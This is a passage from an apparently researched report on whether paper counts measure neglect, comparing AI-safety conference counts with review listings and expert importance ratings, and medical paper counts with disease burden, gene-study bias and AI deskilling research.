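Silva's study and Roytburg and Miller's study have 4,317 papers in common. Silva classed 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics the same way, but only 27% of the 1,882 they had labelled as safety. Silva put another 31% of these safety papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Roytburg and Miller used an older, broader idea of safety that includes making any machine-learning system robust, whereas Silva used the narrower one in the safety policies of leading AI companies. Researchers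 seem to agree fairly well about what AI ethics covers, but not about what AI safety covers.

A classification rule can also largely decide a topic's count in advance. Silva examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black people and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. But Silva classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated the bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva acknowledges that the result partly follows from this rule, and so also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified. Only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the papers in the study. The tracker excludes those conferences, so it would miss much of this work even if its model classified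 every paper correctly.

### Earlier counts from Georgetown

*The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. Computer vision made up 32% over the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312% between the first and last of those years, but its share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too.

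The Georgetown totals are many times larger than the conference counts. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 646 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at Carnegie Mellon University, while the tracker has 585 safety papers from all institutions combined for the same years. ETO searched a far larger collection of English-language articles. It also defined safety research as work on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This definition includes robustness, explanation and bias, but usually excludes public policy, research agendas and arguments about what fairness is.

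The 2% and the 6% for 2025 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that safety's share tripled. ETO used a broader definition but divided by a much larger body of AI research. The tracker's narrower definition gives a share of only 0.7% at its three conferences from 2019 to 2022.

The definition of safety can greatly affect the paper count for a single topic. In an older Georgetown study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by their citations and found eight clusters related to safety, with 15,197 papers in total. The largest had 4,406, nearly all on adversarial examples, which are inputs such as subtly altered photographs that make a model fail. Under Silva's rules, a comparable paper on an image classifier would count as reliability research, though a paper on attacks against language models would still count as safety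 research.

### Work that conference counts miss

The conference studies leave out most preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review), company reports and posts on internet forums. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because reviewers haven't checked them, many reappear later as conference papers and would be counted twice, and no simple search finds all the relevant ones. Excluding informal work is an unusually serious problem in AI safety, because about half of the people whom Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 said they mainly shared their research on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work.

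*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), a yearly review, covers many of these sources and organises about 800 links by research agenda. The reviewers searched arXiv preprints that mention AI safety or alignment, papers by about 120 safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and AI posts on the related site LessWrong. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they started with more than 3,000 candidates from the year to the end of November 2025 and chose the final links by hand.

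| Topic | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Outputs in the Arb Research review, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 22 |
| Biorisk (in the review, tests for help with biological or chemical weapons) | 3 | 6 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 20 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 10 |
| Interpretability | 657 | about 200 |

The review lists more than twice as many outputs on control for one year as the three conferences published in eight. It lists about nine interpretability outputs for each one on control, while the ratio in the tracker is 73 to one. Conference counts therefore seem to understate work on control and biorisk the most, followed by scheming and agent foundations. Interpretability still has by far the most work in both sources.

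The review's figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda, allowed the same work to appear under more than one, and selected items instead of counting everything. A researcher from one organisation pointed out that three entries for its work had working links but titles that didn't exist. The length of the list also depends on how thoroughly the reviewers searched. It grew from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025, although they estimated that the field grows only around 20% a year.

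Even this comparison can't be made for policy, strategy and AI welfare, because Arb Research deliberately left them out. Researchers on these subjects often publish in law, policy or philosophy journals, or in think tank reports, so the tracker's 26 papers on policy and governance are weak evidence of how much work exists.

Company research is even harder to count. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's safety share appeared to fall over time, but a reader noted that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. Another commenter objected that leading companies publish little of their work on making their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate what fraction of their research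 is about safety. The number of papers on a topic can also be a poor guide to how many people work on it. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work in some sense on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' behaviour through training, but its review lists only 18 outputs under the topic's two main headings. It lists 44 for sparse coding, a single technique for finding concepts inside a model.

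Some work useful to AI safety doesn't mention safety. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Safety researchers now cite such cases as examples of a badly specified reward, but a search for safety papers would miss the original paper.

### What the counts can support

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish very little on AI welfare or biorisk and a great deal on interpretability, and safety takes up a larger share of their programmes than it did in 2022. These findings hold under every method used here, so a researcher choosing a topic can rely on them, at least for those conferences.

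The ratio of 73 to one doesn't show whether control is neglected without a measure of importance. Part of the gap may exist because interpretability has more questions that a small team can answer in time for a conference deadline.

There is some evidence that topics receive more papers when they are easier to publish on. In Silva's study, 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and only about 1% on studies of people, which suggests that topics with an existing test have an advantage at these conferences. Arb Research admits a similar bias in its own list, which mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people already know how to write papers about.

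The tracker's makers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, which would have at least partly measured its importance. They left the score out because language models judged relevance poorly and even human judgements sometimes conflicted.

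## Paper counts compared with expert ratings of importance

One way to measure importance without counting papers is to ask experts. Researchers choosing a project have to think about deadlines, funding and reviewers, but in a survey they can rate a problem as important even if it would be very hard to publish on. If paper counts mainly reflect importance, topics that experts rate highly should also tend to have many papers.

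### A survey of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed ratings of this kind for AI safety. The survey team invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas in 20 categories, and 53 people rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

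The statement on importance was that resolving the sub-area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The statement on tractability was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the sub-area's underlying challenges.

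These are the six highest and six lowest mean scores for importance:

| Research area | Mean importance | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 3 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4 |
| Restricting access to a model's parameters | 4.75 | 4 |
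| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 9 |
| Mathematical theory of why deep learning works | 2.67 | 3 |
| Which solutions training algorithms tend to find | 2.67 | 3 |
| Letting models look up information during early training | 2.60 | 5 |
| Computations that the standard model architecture cannot do | 2.33 | 3 |
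| Why very large models can generalise better than medium-sized ones | 2.00 | 3 |
| How a model's error varies with its parameters | 2.00 | 3 |

Four of the six lowest-rated areas belong to one category, the general theory of deep learning. Each area had three raters, presumably the same three, so the category's low ratings may reflect only three people's opinions.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by "promise", which is mean importance multiplied by mean tractability. Restricting access to a model's parameters scored only 2.75 for tractability and so came 44th out of 76 on promise. Predicting emergent abilities came first, and most of the other areas in the top ten involved testing models for dangerous capabilities.

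The raters disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. They disagreed second most about analysing the features and circuits inside models, which is a central part of interpretability. Seven people rated the importance of this analysis, with a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95, which is very high for a five-point scale. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would produce those figures. The theoretical foundations of interpretability were also among the ten most disputed areas, so experts are divided over parts of the topic that has by far the most conference papers.

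### A rank correlation for nine topics

Nine of the 17 topics in the conference tracker match areas in the survey reasonably well. The matching and the calculation that follows are original to this report.

Some topics match several areas, in which case the score is the mean of the areas' ratings:

- Interpretability combines four areas: its foundations, the validation of its methods, features and circuits, and how a model's internal workings develop during training.
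- Scalable oversight combines debate between models, iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker models to help train stronger ones) and recursive reward modelling (splitting a hard task into parts that are easier to judge).
- Dangerous-capability evaluations combine tests for weapons and for cyberattacks.
- Agent foundations combine decision theory and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

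| Topic | Papers | Rank by papers | Mean importance | Rank by importance | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 1 | 3.74 | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 2 | 3.25 | 9 | −7 | 49 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 3 | 3.77 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 4 | 4.59 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 5 | 4.67 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 6 | 4.57 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
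| Scheming and deception | 34 | 7 | 4.75 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 8 | 3.63 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 9 | 4.07 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 160. When no items tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of items. Here that gives 1 − (6 × 160)/(9 × 80), or about −0.33. The topics with more papers tend to have slightly lower ratings.

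With only nine topics, this correlation is weak evidence of any relationship. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero nearly 40% of the time. Statistical significance at the usual 5% level would require a correlation of about 0.7 in either direction. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 0.4, which is compatible with a strong negative relationship, a modest positive one or none. If the ratings are a fair measure of importance, a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

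The result also depends on how the topics are matched. Scoring interpretability by its best-rated area, the validation of its methods (4.38), changes the correlation to −0.17. Using all seven scored areas in the survey's interpretability category, which average 3.90, gives −0.30. Adding control as a tenth topic, with 9 papers and a rating of 4.00, also gives −0.30. Then adding alignment training, with 457 papers and an average rating of 3.57 across seven areas, gives −0.44. None of these correlations differs reliably from zero. All are negative, but they share most of their data, so they aren't independent results.

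Difficulty doesn't seem to explain why researchers publish less on some important topics, because the experts also considered most of the less-published topics tractable. Scheming, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations all scored above 4.2 for tractability, compared with 3.47 for interpretability and 3.00 for adversarial robustness. Across the nine topics, the rank correlation between paper count and tractability is about −0.23. However, the experts were rating the effect of an extra $10 million, which should usually achieve more in a small field than in a crowded one, so the small topics may have scored higher partly because of their size.

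### Problems with the comparison

Only 3 to 14 people rated each area used here, and no area in the survey had more than 16 raters. Four people rated the importance of evaluating scheming and deception. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the topic would have dropped from first to fourth and the correlation would have moved from −0.33 to −0.23.

The raters were also not a random sample of people who understand AI safety. O'Brien and colleagues chose papers as examples of each area and mainly invited their first authors, who then picked the categories they knew, so many people probably rated their own field. Someone who considered working on a topic and decided that it wasn't worth the effort is unlikely to have rated it. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check how far people favoured their own work. Not everyone can have done so, given the scores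 of 2.00 from people who said they knew deep learning theory.

If raters favour their own fields equally, the correlation would not change, because adding half a point to every topic would leave the order the same. But researchers in small, new fields may be more committed than those in large ones, since they joined when there was less to gain. That would raise the scores of small topics more than those of large ones and lower the correlation.

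O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 of the 105 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area in fairness, ethics, privacy, accountability and the safety of systems other than language models. Invitations were spread roughly evenly across the categories, but responses were not. The survey's results therefore leave out several subjects with large literatures, and including them could change the relationship between paper counts and importance ratings in either direction.

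The nine topics in the comparison also span a narrow range of importance, from 3.25 to 4.75. Areas that scored around 2, such as the study of how a model's error varies with its parameters, don't appear in the tracker's safety counts because most of that work is general machine learning. Counts might therefore separate important problems from unimportant ones quite well but still fail to rank topics that experts consider fairly important.

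Finally, the counts and ratings cover different periods. The tracker counts papers from 2019 to 2026, which favours older topics such as adversarial robustness over newer ones such as scheming. The effect is probably small because few of the papers predate 2024, but it could matter for topics with similar totals. About three quarters of the papers come from conferences held after the survey closed. A better comparison would use many more topics and count work published in a fixed period after the ratings, including work outside conferences.

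O'Brien and colleagues conclude that dangerous-capability evaluations are "undercapitalized relative to" their importance. Their survey's ratings support the claim that this work is important, but it didn't measure how much money or effort any area receives. The most direct evidence of a shortage is that five of the 31 respondents who prioritised this kind of work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck.

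### How the question changes the ranking

More raters wouldn't solve every problem, because "importance" can mean different things in a questionnaire. O'Brien and colleagues' survey measured how strongly raters agreed that an area would "significantly" reduce severe harm, not how large they thought the reduction would be. A rater could strongly agree whether the reduction was a tenth or a half. The survey's threshold of 100 deaths for severe harm also puts a serious industrial accident in the same category as human extinction.

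The same panel of experts can rank risks quite differently depending on the question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them the group's answers and reasons between rounds so they could revise their own. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Everyone also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that were prominent outside their own expertise, or cared about harms that the severity scale didn't capture.

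AI welfare has only two papers in the tracker, and Saeri and colleagues' experts gave it low severity scores. The scale's design made low scores likely, because it covered harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, but not to AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

Ratings of risks are also a poor substitute for ratings of research. A risk can be severe even if more papers would do little to reduce it, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk was.

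Experts may also rate nearly everything as important. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They rated 13 governance problems on a scale from 0 to 3, and nearly all of the problems averaged about 2.5. The clearest exception was reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China, which averaged 1.8, although the American public gave it 2.5. When most scores are this close, small differences in wording or choice of respondents can reorder the list.

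In the same survey, 68% of the researchers said that AI safety should have a higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey that used a different definition. This is better evidence of neglect than a low paper count alone, because respondents were comparing the subject's merits with the attention they thought it received. However, the result applies to AI safety as a whole, defined broadly to include making systems more robust and trustworthy.

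### Fashion and self-interest

Expert ratings may not be independent of paper counts, since there is experimental evidence that a paper's popularity affects how researchers judge it. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors about papers they had cited. About 15% of the questionnaires, chosen at random, showed how often the paper had been cited and how that ranked in its field. Seeing this information lowered ratings of quality, significance, novelty and generalisability for papers in the less-cited half, but had no substantial effect on ratings of the more-cited half.

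If experts treat topics in the same way, they will underrate problems with small literatures, and ratings will match paper counts more closely than they should, though this extrapolates a long way from single papers to whole topics. The nine-topic comparison shows no sign of such a match, so either the effect was weak in O'Brien and colleagues' survey or something else outweighed it.

Researchers' opinions of work they know well can differ a great deal from its citation counts. According to *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016), researchers comparing two of their own papers preferred the more-cited one 61% of the time. For pairs of top-cited papers, the figure was 51%, close to chance.

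Fashion could also make ratings and counts disagree, because experts hear about a new topic in conversations, talks and preprints long before it has many conference papers. A sudden enthusiasm for AI agents in late 2024, for example, would have raised the ratings for monitoring and multi-agent safety immediately but their cumulative paper counts only slowly. Experts might therefore rate a little-published topic highly because they have noticed real neglect or because the topic has just become fashionable. One survey can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated surveys could show whether the high ratings last.

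Some experts have a financial interest in how problems are rated. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks work on AI security by importance and cost-effectiveness, with help from more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society. Specifications for high-level red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked whether the method favoured the company. The ranking may well be sound. People who know a practical problem best often make their living from it, so excluding everyone with a financial interest would also exclude much of the expertise.

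### The missing survey in philosophy

There appears to be no survey in which professional philosophers rate the importance of philosophical problems, so the comparison made above for AI safety is not yet possible for philosophy, even roughly.

The best-known surveys of the profession, the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, are about what philosophers believe. A typical item is "God: theism or atheism?" The 2020 survey had 100 such questions, and each participant answered at least 50, according to PhilPeople's *Survey questions*. The answers don't show how important philosophers consider each question, since a philosopher could give a firm answer to one they consider trivial or have no view on one they consider the deepest in the subject. The level of disagreement doesn't show this either, since philosophers can be evenly split on a minor question.

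The survey's other data are poor substitutes for importance ratings. Participants could choose to answer more than the minimum number of questions, so the number who answered each optional question might indicate interest, but it would also reflect how familiar and easy the question was. The survey also recorded participants' areas of specialisation, but the number of specialists in an area is one cause of its publication volume, so it would not be an independent measure of importance.

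The choice of questions doesn't rank them by importance either. The organisers consulted many philosophers about the 70 questions they added in 2020, so each one's inclusion suggests that somebody thought it worth asking. But the organisers were cautious about judging importance. PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* says that they left some options out of a question on philosophical methods partly because they "didn't want to be seen as evaluating the importance of major philosophical traditions". The Point's *where the light is better*, an essay on the 2020 results, opens with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. A list of familiar questions is a similarly limited guide to importance, because it is unlikely to include a neglected problem.

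The nearest equivalent to a survey of problems' importance is a survey of journal quality. *Ranking Philosophy Journals* asked philosophers to score journals from 1 to 5 for quality and instructed them to give their own assessment, not the journal's reputation. A survey of problems would need a similar instruction. It would also have to specify whether "important" means that other conclusions depend on the problem or that its answer would be worth having for its own sake.

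The distinction between personal judgement and reputation matters because philosophers can be wrong about what their colleagues think. PhilPapers suggested in its notes on the design of the 2009 survey that a field's received wisdom may depend less on what most people in it believe than on what they think most others believe. The organisers asked philosophers to predict the results, and the predictions were often quite inaccurate. Philosophers who rated problems by what they thought was the profession's opinion might therefore report a consensus that doesn't exist.

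## Paper counts compared with measured harm and need

Expert ratings are opinions, and the experts have usually read the literature being counted. Medicine has a measure of importance based mainly on illness and death. Epidemiologists estimate the burden of each disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost. They add the years lost to early death to the years spent ill, counting each year of illness as a fraction that depends on its severity. If one person dies 30 years early and another spends ten years with a condition that has a severity weight of 0.2, the total is 32 DALYs.

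The severity weights involve value judgements. But a disease isn't assigned more DALYs just because it becomes popular to study, so comparing burden with paper counts is not circular.

### How local needs produce a global mismatch

Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, compared paper counts with disease burden for 111 conditions. They measured burden using the World Health Organization's estimates of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) for 2002 and 2004, and counted the papers on each condition in the year after each estimate, about 3.8 million in all. They also estimated the market for treating each condition by multiplying each country's DALYs from that condition by its income per person and adding up the results.

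Market size predicted the number of papers better than disease burden did. Each extra $10 billion of market was associated with 3.6% more papers. Among conditions with equal markets, each extra 10 million DALYs was associated with 5.1% fewer papers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10.7% fewer to 1.0% more. Evans and colleagues describe the negative relationship in their abstract as significant for every type of article, but these figures don't support that for papers as a whole. The evidence is stronger for clinical trials, where the decrease was 11.2% and the interval just excludes zero.

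If two conditions have equal markets, the one that causes more DALYs must affect poorer people on average. The result therefore suggests that illness attracts few extra papers when it mainly affects people with low incomes, not that researchers ignore burden altogether.

Evans and colleagues found that each additional 10 million DALYs a disease caused in a country was associated with 74% more papers by that country's researchers, although the interval was wide (17% to 131%). The same number of DALYs worldwide was associated with only 1% more papers.

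Researchers in every country can match their papers to local needs and still, taken together, publish more on the problem that causes less harm worldwide. In an invented example, a rich country has 9 DALYs from cancer and 1 from malaria, while a poor country has 30 from cancer and 60 from malaria. The rich country publishes 80 papers and the poor one 20, and each divides its papers in proportion to its own burden. Cancer then gets about 79 papers for 39 DALYs, and malaria about 21 papers for 61 DALYs.

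The imbalance in the example is realistic. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) compares DALYs for 134 diseases in 2010 with papers from 2010 to 2014. High-income countries bore 10% of the world's disease burden and produced nearly 80% of the papers. Diseases that weigh most heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, caused 13% of the burden and received 34% of the papers. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, caused 14% of the burden and received 4% of the papers. The first group therefore received roughly ten times as many papers per DALY as the second.

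Even diseases that burden rich and poor countries about equally, such as depression and schizophrenia, received half as many papers per DALY as the diseases of rich countries. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also found that researchers in middle-income countries get more citations for work on rich countries' diseases, which may draw them away from local needs. But leading journals did not favor those diseases.

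Even within a single national funder, funding only loosely matches disease burden. *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health* reports that burden, measured in DALYs, explained 39% of the variation in the agency's funding between diseases in a 1999 study, and 33% in a later study of its 2006 funding. Participation in clinical trials, relative to disease burden, also varies far more between countries than between diseases. *Global Inequalities in Clinical Trials Participation* (Lou, Díaz-Faes and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of participants in 62,654 trials with the burden of each disease in each country. Differences between countries accounted for 93.5% of the variation in the ratio of participants to burden, and differences between diseases for 2.7%. These figures concern trial participants, so they support the geographical explanation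 only indirectly.

### The diseases furthest out of line

The newest comparison covers only infectious diseases. In *Research intensity for neglected tropical diseases and other infectious diseases*, Komorizono, Tamaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the logarithms of burden and paper count for 67 diseases in 2020–2023, so burden explained about 17% of the variation. They also fitted a trend line and looked for diseases unusually far from it. In *Global distribution of research efforts*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) used 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 to compare each disease group's share of papers with its share of DALYs.

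| Comparison | More papers than burden suggests | Fewer papers than burden suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, 19 broad groups | cancers, hormonal disorders (including diabetes), skin diseases | infectious and parasitic diseases, respiratory infections, conditions around birth |
| Schmallenbach and colleagues, 16 broad groups | cancers, neurological disorders, digestive diseases | cardiovascular diseases, maternal and neonatal disorders, respiratory infections |
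| Komorizono and colleagues, 67 infectious diseases | COVID-19, HIV, influenza, Zika | paratyphoid fever |

Cancer has a large surplus of papers in both broad comparisons, while respiratory infections and conditions around birth have a shortage. Results for single infections are harder to interpret, because a comparison among infections can't show neglect that affects most of them. HIV has many papers for an infectious disease, but Yegros-Yegros and colleagues placed it in a group that received only a fifth as many papers per DALY as the diseases of rich countries.

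A problem can have few papers for good reason. Doctors already know how to prevent many deaths in childbirth. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues point out that more biomedical research is not the solution where patients can't get existing treatments. By the earlier definitions, such a problem is important, but further research on it may have low tractability.

### Whether research responds when needs change

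A literature can be out of proportion to need even as the mismatch shrinks. Schmallenbach and colleagues tracked the mismatch with a measure that equals zero when the shares of papers and DALYs match exactly. It fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, which looks like evidence of a research system correcting itself.

To find the cause, they recalculated the trend with the distribution of papers fixed as it was in 1999, and the mismatch fell by almost exactly as much. When they instead fixed the distribution of DALYs and let the papers change, the mismatch didn't fall at all. The improvement came from a decline in infectious disease, which had few papers for its burden, while each disease's share of papers hardly changed. Allowing ten years for research to catch up made no difference.

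COVID-19 was an exception. The disease group that includes it, respiratory infections and tuberculosis, rose from about 8% of the world's DALYs in 2019 to 16% in 2021. Its share of papers rose from 3% to between 12% and 14% as early as 2020. Researchers can therefore change topic quickly, at least when the need is obvious and money is available.

Zhou, Garg and Fetzer (2026), in *(How) Do Health Shocks Reallocate Research Direction?*, give a more favourable account of ordinary years. They compared papers with disease burden in 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2021 and estimated how much a country's output on a disease changes when the disease's burden there changes by 1%. *Geography of Medical Knowledge*, an extended abstract from the same project, reports that this responsiveness more than doubled over the period. This is compatible with Schmallenbach and colleagues' findings,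 because national research can become more responsive to national needs while the worldwide distribution of papers stays much the same if rich countries still publish most of them, as they do. The project also used about 300,000 papers from leading general medical journals, a much narrower selection than Schmallenbach and colleagues' 8.6 million.

Zhou and colleagues also used more than 3,000 World Health Organization outbreak alerts as natural experiments. An alert's timing depends on the outbreak and very little on researchers' existing plans, so a jump in papers afterwards is good evidence that researchers responded. The number of papers rose quickly after alerts, and it rose more in the 2010s than in the 1990s. But the increases were largest for high-profile diseases such as COVID-19, Ebola and Zika, and smaller and shorter for malaria and diarrhoeal disease. Alerts bring news coverage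 and emergency funding as well as information about need, and persistent diseases rarely get such a sudden increase in attention and money.

### Why a minority of genes receives most of the papers

Some of the best evidence on what drives topic choice comes from genetics, where the list of possible topics is nearly complete. Humans have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins. About 5% of them account for half of the papers on these genes, according to *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018).

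Stoeger and colleagues collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on each remaining gene, repeating this with different random splits. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64. A model using only 15 of the features reached 0.61. Those 15 included the length of the gene, how much of its protein a cell makes, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Many of these features affect how easily researchers could detect and study a gene with older methods.

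Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87. The 430 features alone explained roughly 41% of the variation in the genes' ranks, and the features combined with those paper counts explained roughly 76%, judging by the squared correlations.

Stoeger and colleagues found that a gene's medical relevance added little to predictions of its funding from the US National Institutes of Health, which has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of papers about the gene. A model based on gene characteristics and the history of related genes predicted funding with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody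 had followed it up until shortly before the study.

These results do not fully separate importance from convenience. Mutations in a gene may be harmful because the gene does something essential, and biologists may study the same gene in mice and humans because it matters in both. The most-studied genes were also three to five times as likely as others to show genetic signs of importance. Stoeger and colleagues contrast this with a 13-fold difference in attention and conclude that well-studied genes get too much attention. But the two ratios are hard to compare, because one concerns how often genes show a sign of importance and the other how much work they receive. A few genes could matter much more than the rest, and the first ratio would not show it.

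*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that heavily studied genes have changed less during evolution and are more active in the body's tissues. Both traits could be signs of importance, but they also make a gene easier to study, particularly in other animals. Genes linked to rare "orphan" diseases had fewer papers.

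Other work gives stronger reasons to suspect habit. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, little-studied genes often turn up as hits in large experiments, but researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. The same thing seems to have happened even when researchers turned to an urgent new problem. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that, early in the pandemic, scientists overlooked genes that genome-wide data had linked to COVID-19 unless those genes were already well studied.

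### AI's effects on skills and mental health

Chalkidis and Søgaard make a similar argument about AI, comparing the attention that risks receive with evidence of harm. For 2025, their keyword search found ten papers on threats to people's thinking and mental health, or about one in 1,800 papers. Two of the ten were about addiction to AI, and none was about deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill handed over to AI. The risks with the most papers were false information and discrimination.

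The evidence for deskilling includes some direct tests of ability. Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors' own performance at colonoscopies became substantially worse after they had worked with AI assistance. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues with almost 1,000 consultants who were learning data science, those with AI did better on the tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about what they had learned. In a study of 52 novice programmers, Shen and Tamkin found that those with access to AI were weaker at understanding and debugging code.

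Only the colonoscopy study directly shows people losing a skill they already had, because the trials of consultants and programmers concern skills that people failed to acquire. Much of the remaining evidence is correlational. Surveys link reliance on AI to less critical thinking, but people who think less critically may rely on AI more. Fang and colleagues followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Loneliness and dependence could be causes of heavy use, results of it, or both.

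Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the small number of papers:

- **Regulation:** companies give priority to harms that existing laws cover, such as discrimination.
- **Commercial incentives:** companies want users to trust and enjoy their products, and have little reason to encourage people to use them less.
- **Tangibility:** a toxic sentence is visible in a model's output, while the loss of a skill develops slowly in a person.
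- **Easy progress:** researchers under pressure to publish choose problems for which they already have data and tests.
- **Research capture:** academics follow the agenda of the companies that dominate the field.

All five are plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't test them, and they say in a footnote that the list is "heavily based on our perception". Tangibility and easy progress fit Silva's finding that nearly all safety papers rely on automated measurements. They may also partly justify the gap, since a problem that is hard to measure may be less tractable. Regulation, commercial incentives and research capture are extrinsic factors, and testing them requires evidence about how companies influence what researchers study.

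A simpler explanation is that researchers publish work on deskilling elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard's evidence comes largely from studies of doctors, students and office workers, which fit better in medical, educational or psychological journals. They acknowledge that academics and the media have given the subject considerable attention. Their count is good evidence that the people who build and test language models rarely publish on deskilling at these conferences, but weaker evidence that the subject is neglected in general.

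### From present harm to importance

A harm can be documented before anyone has measured its size. AI addiction isn't yet a formal diagnosis, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say that epidemiological data on its extent are still missing. Suppose a billion people use AI and addiction has a severity weight of 0.1. The burden is then 100,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year if one user in 1,000 is addicted, and 5 million if one in 20 is. Nobody can say how many papers the problem deserves without knowing which figure is closer. Deskilling is even harder to measure in DALYs, because they would eventually include the harm from a tumour that a doctor misses but not a programmer's poorer understanding of code.

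Present harm is also a poor guide to harms that have not yet occurred. COVID-19 had caused no DALYs in 2018, so a rule that allocated papers strictly by current burden would have given it none. Under the same rule, hardly anyone would test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, although the experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated this work among the most important in AI safety. Schmallenbach and colleagues accept that research has to anticipate future needs as well as respond to current ones.

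One remedy is to use expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A disaster that would cause 2 billion DALYs and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected burden of 2 million DALYs a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected burden falls to 20,000. For events without precedent, this probability comes from models and expert judgement, so the estimate lacks much of the independence that made disease burden useful.

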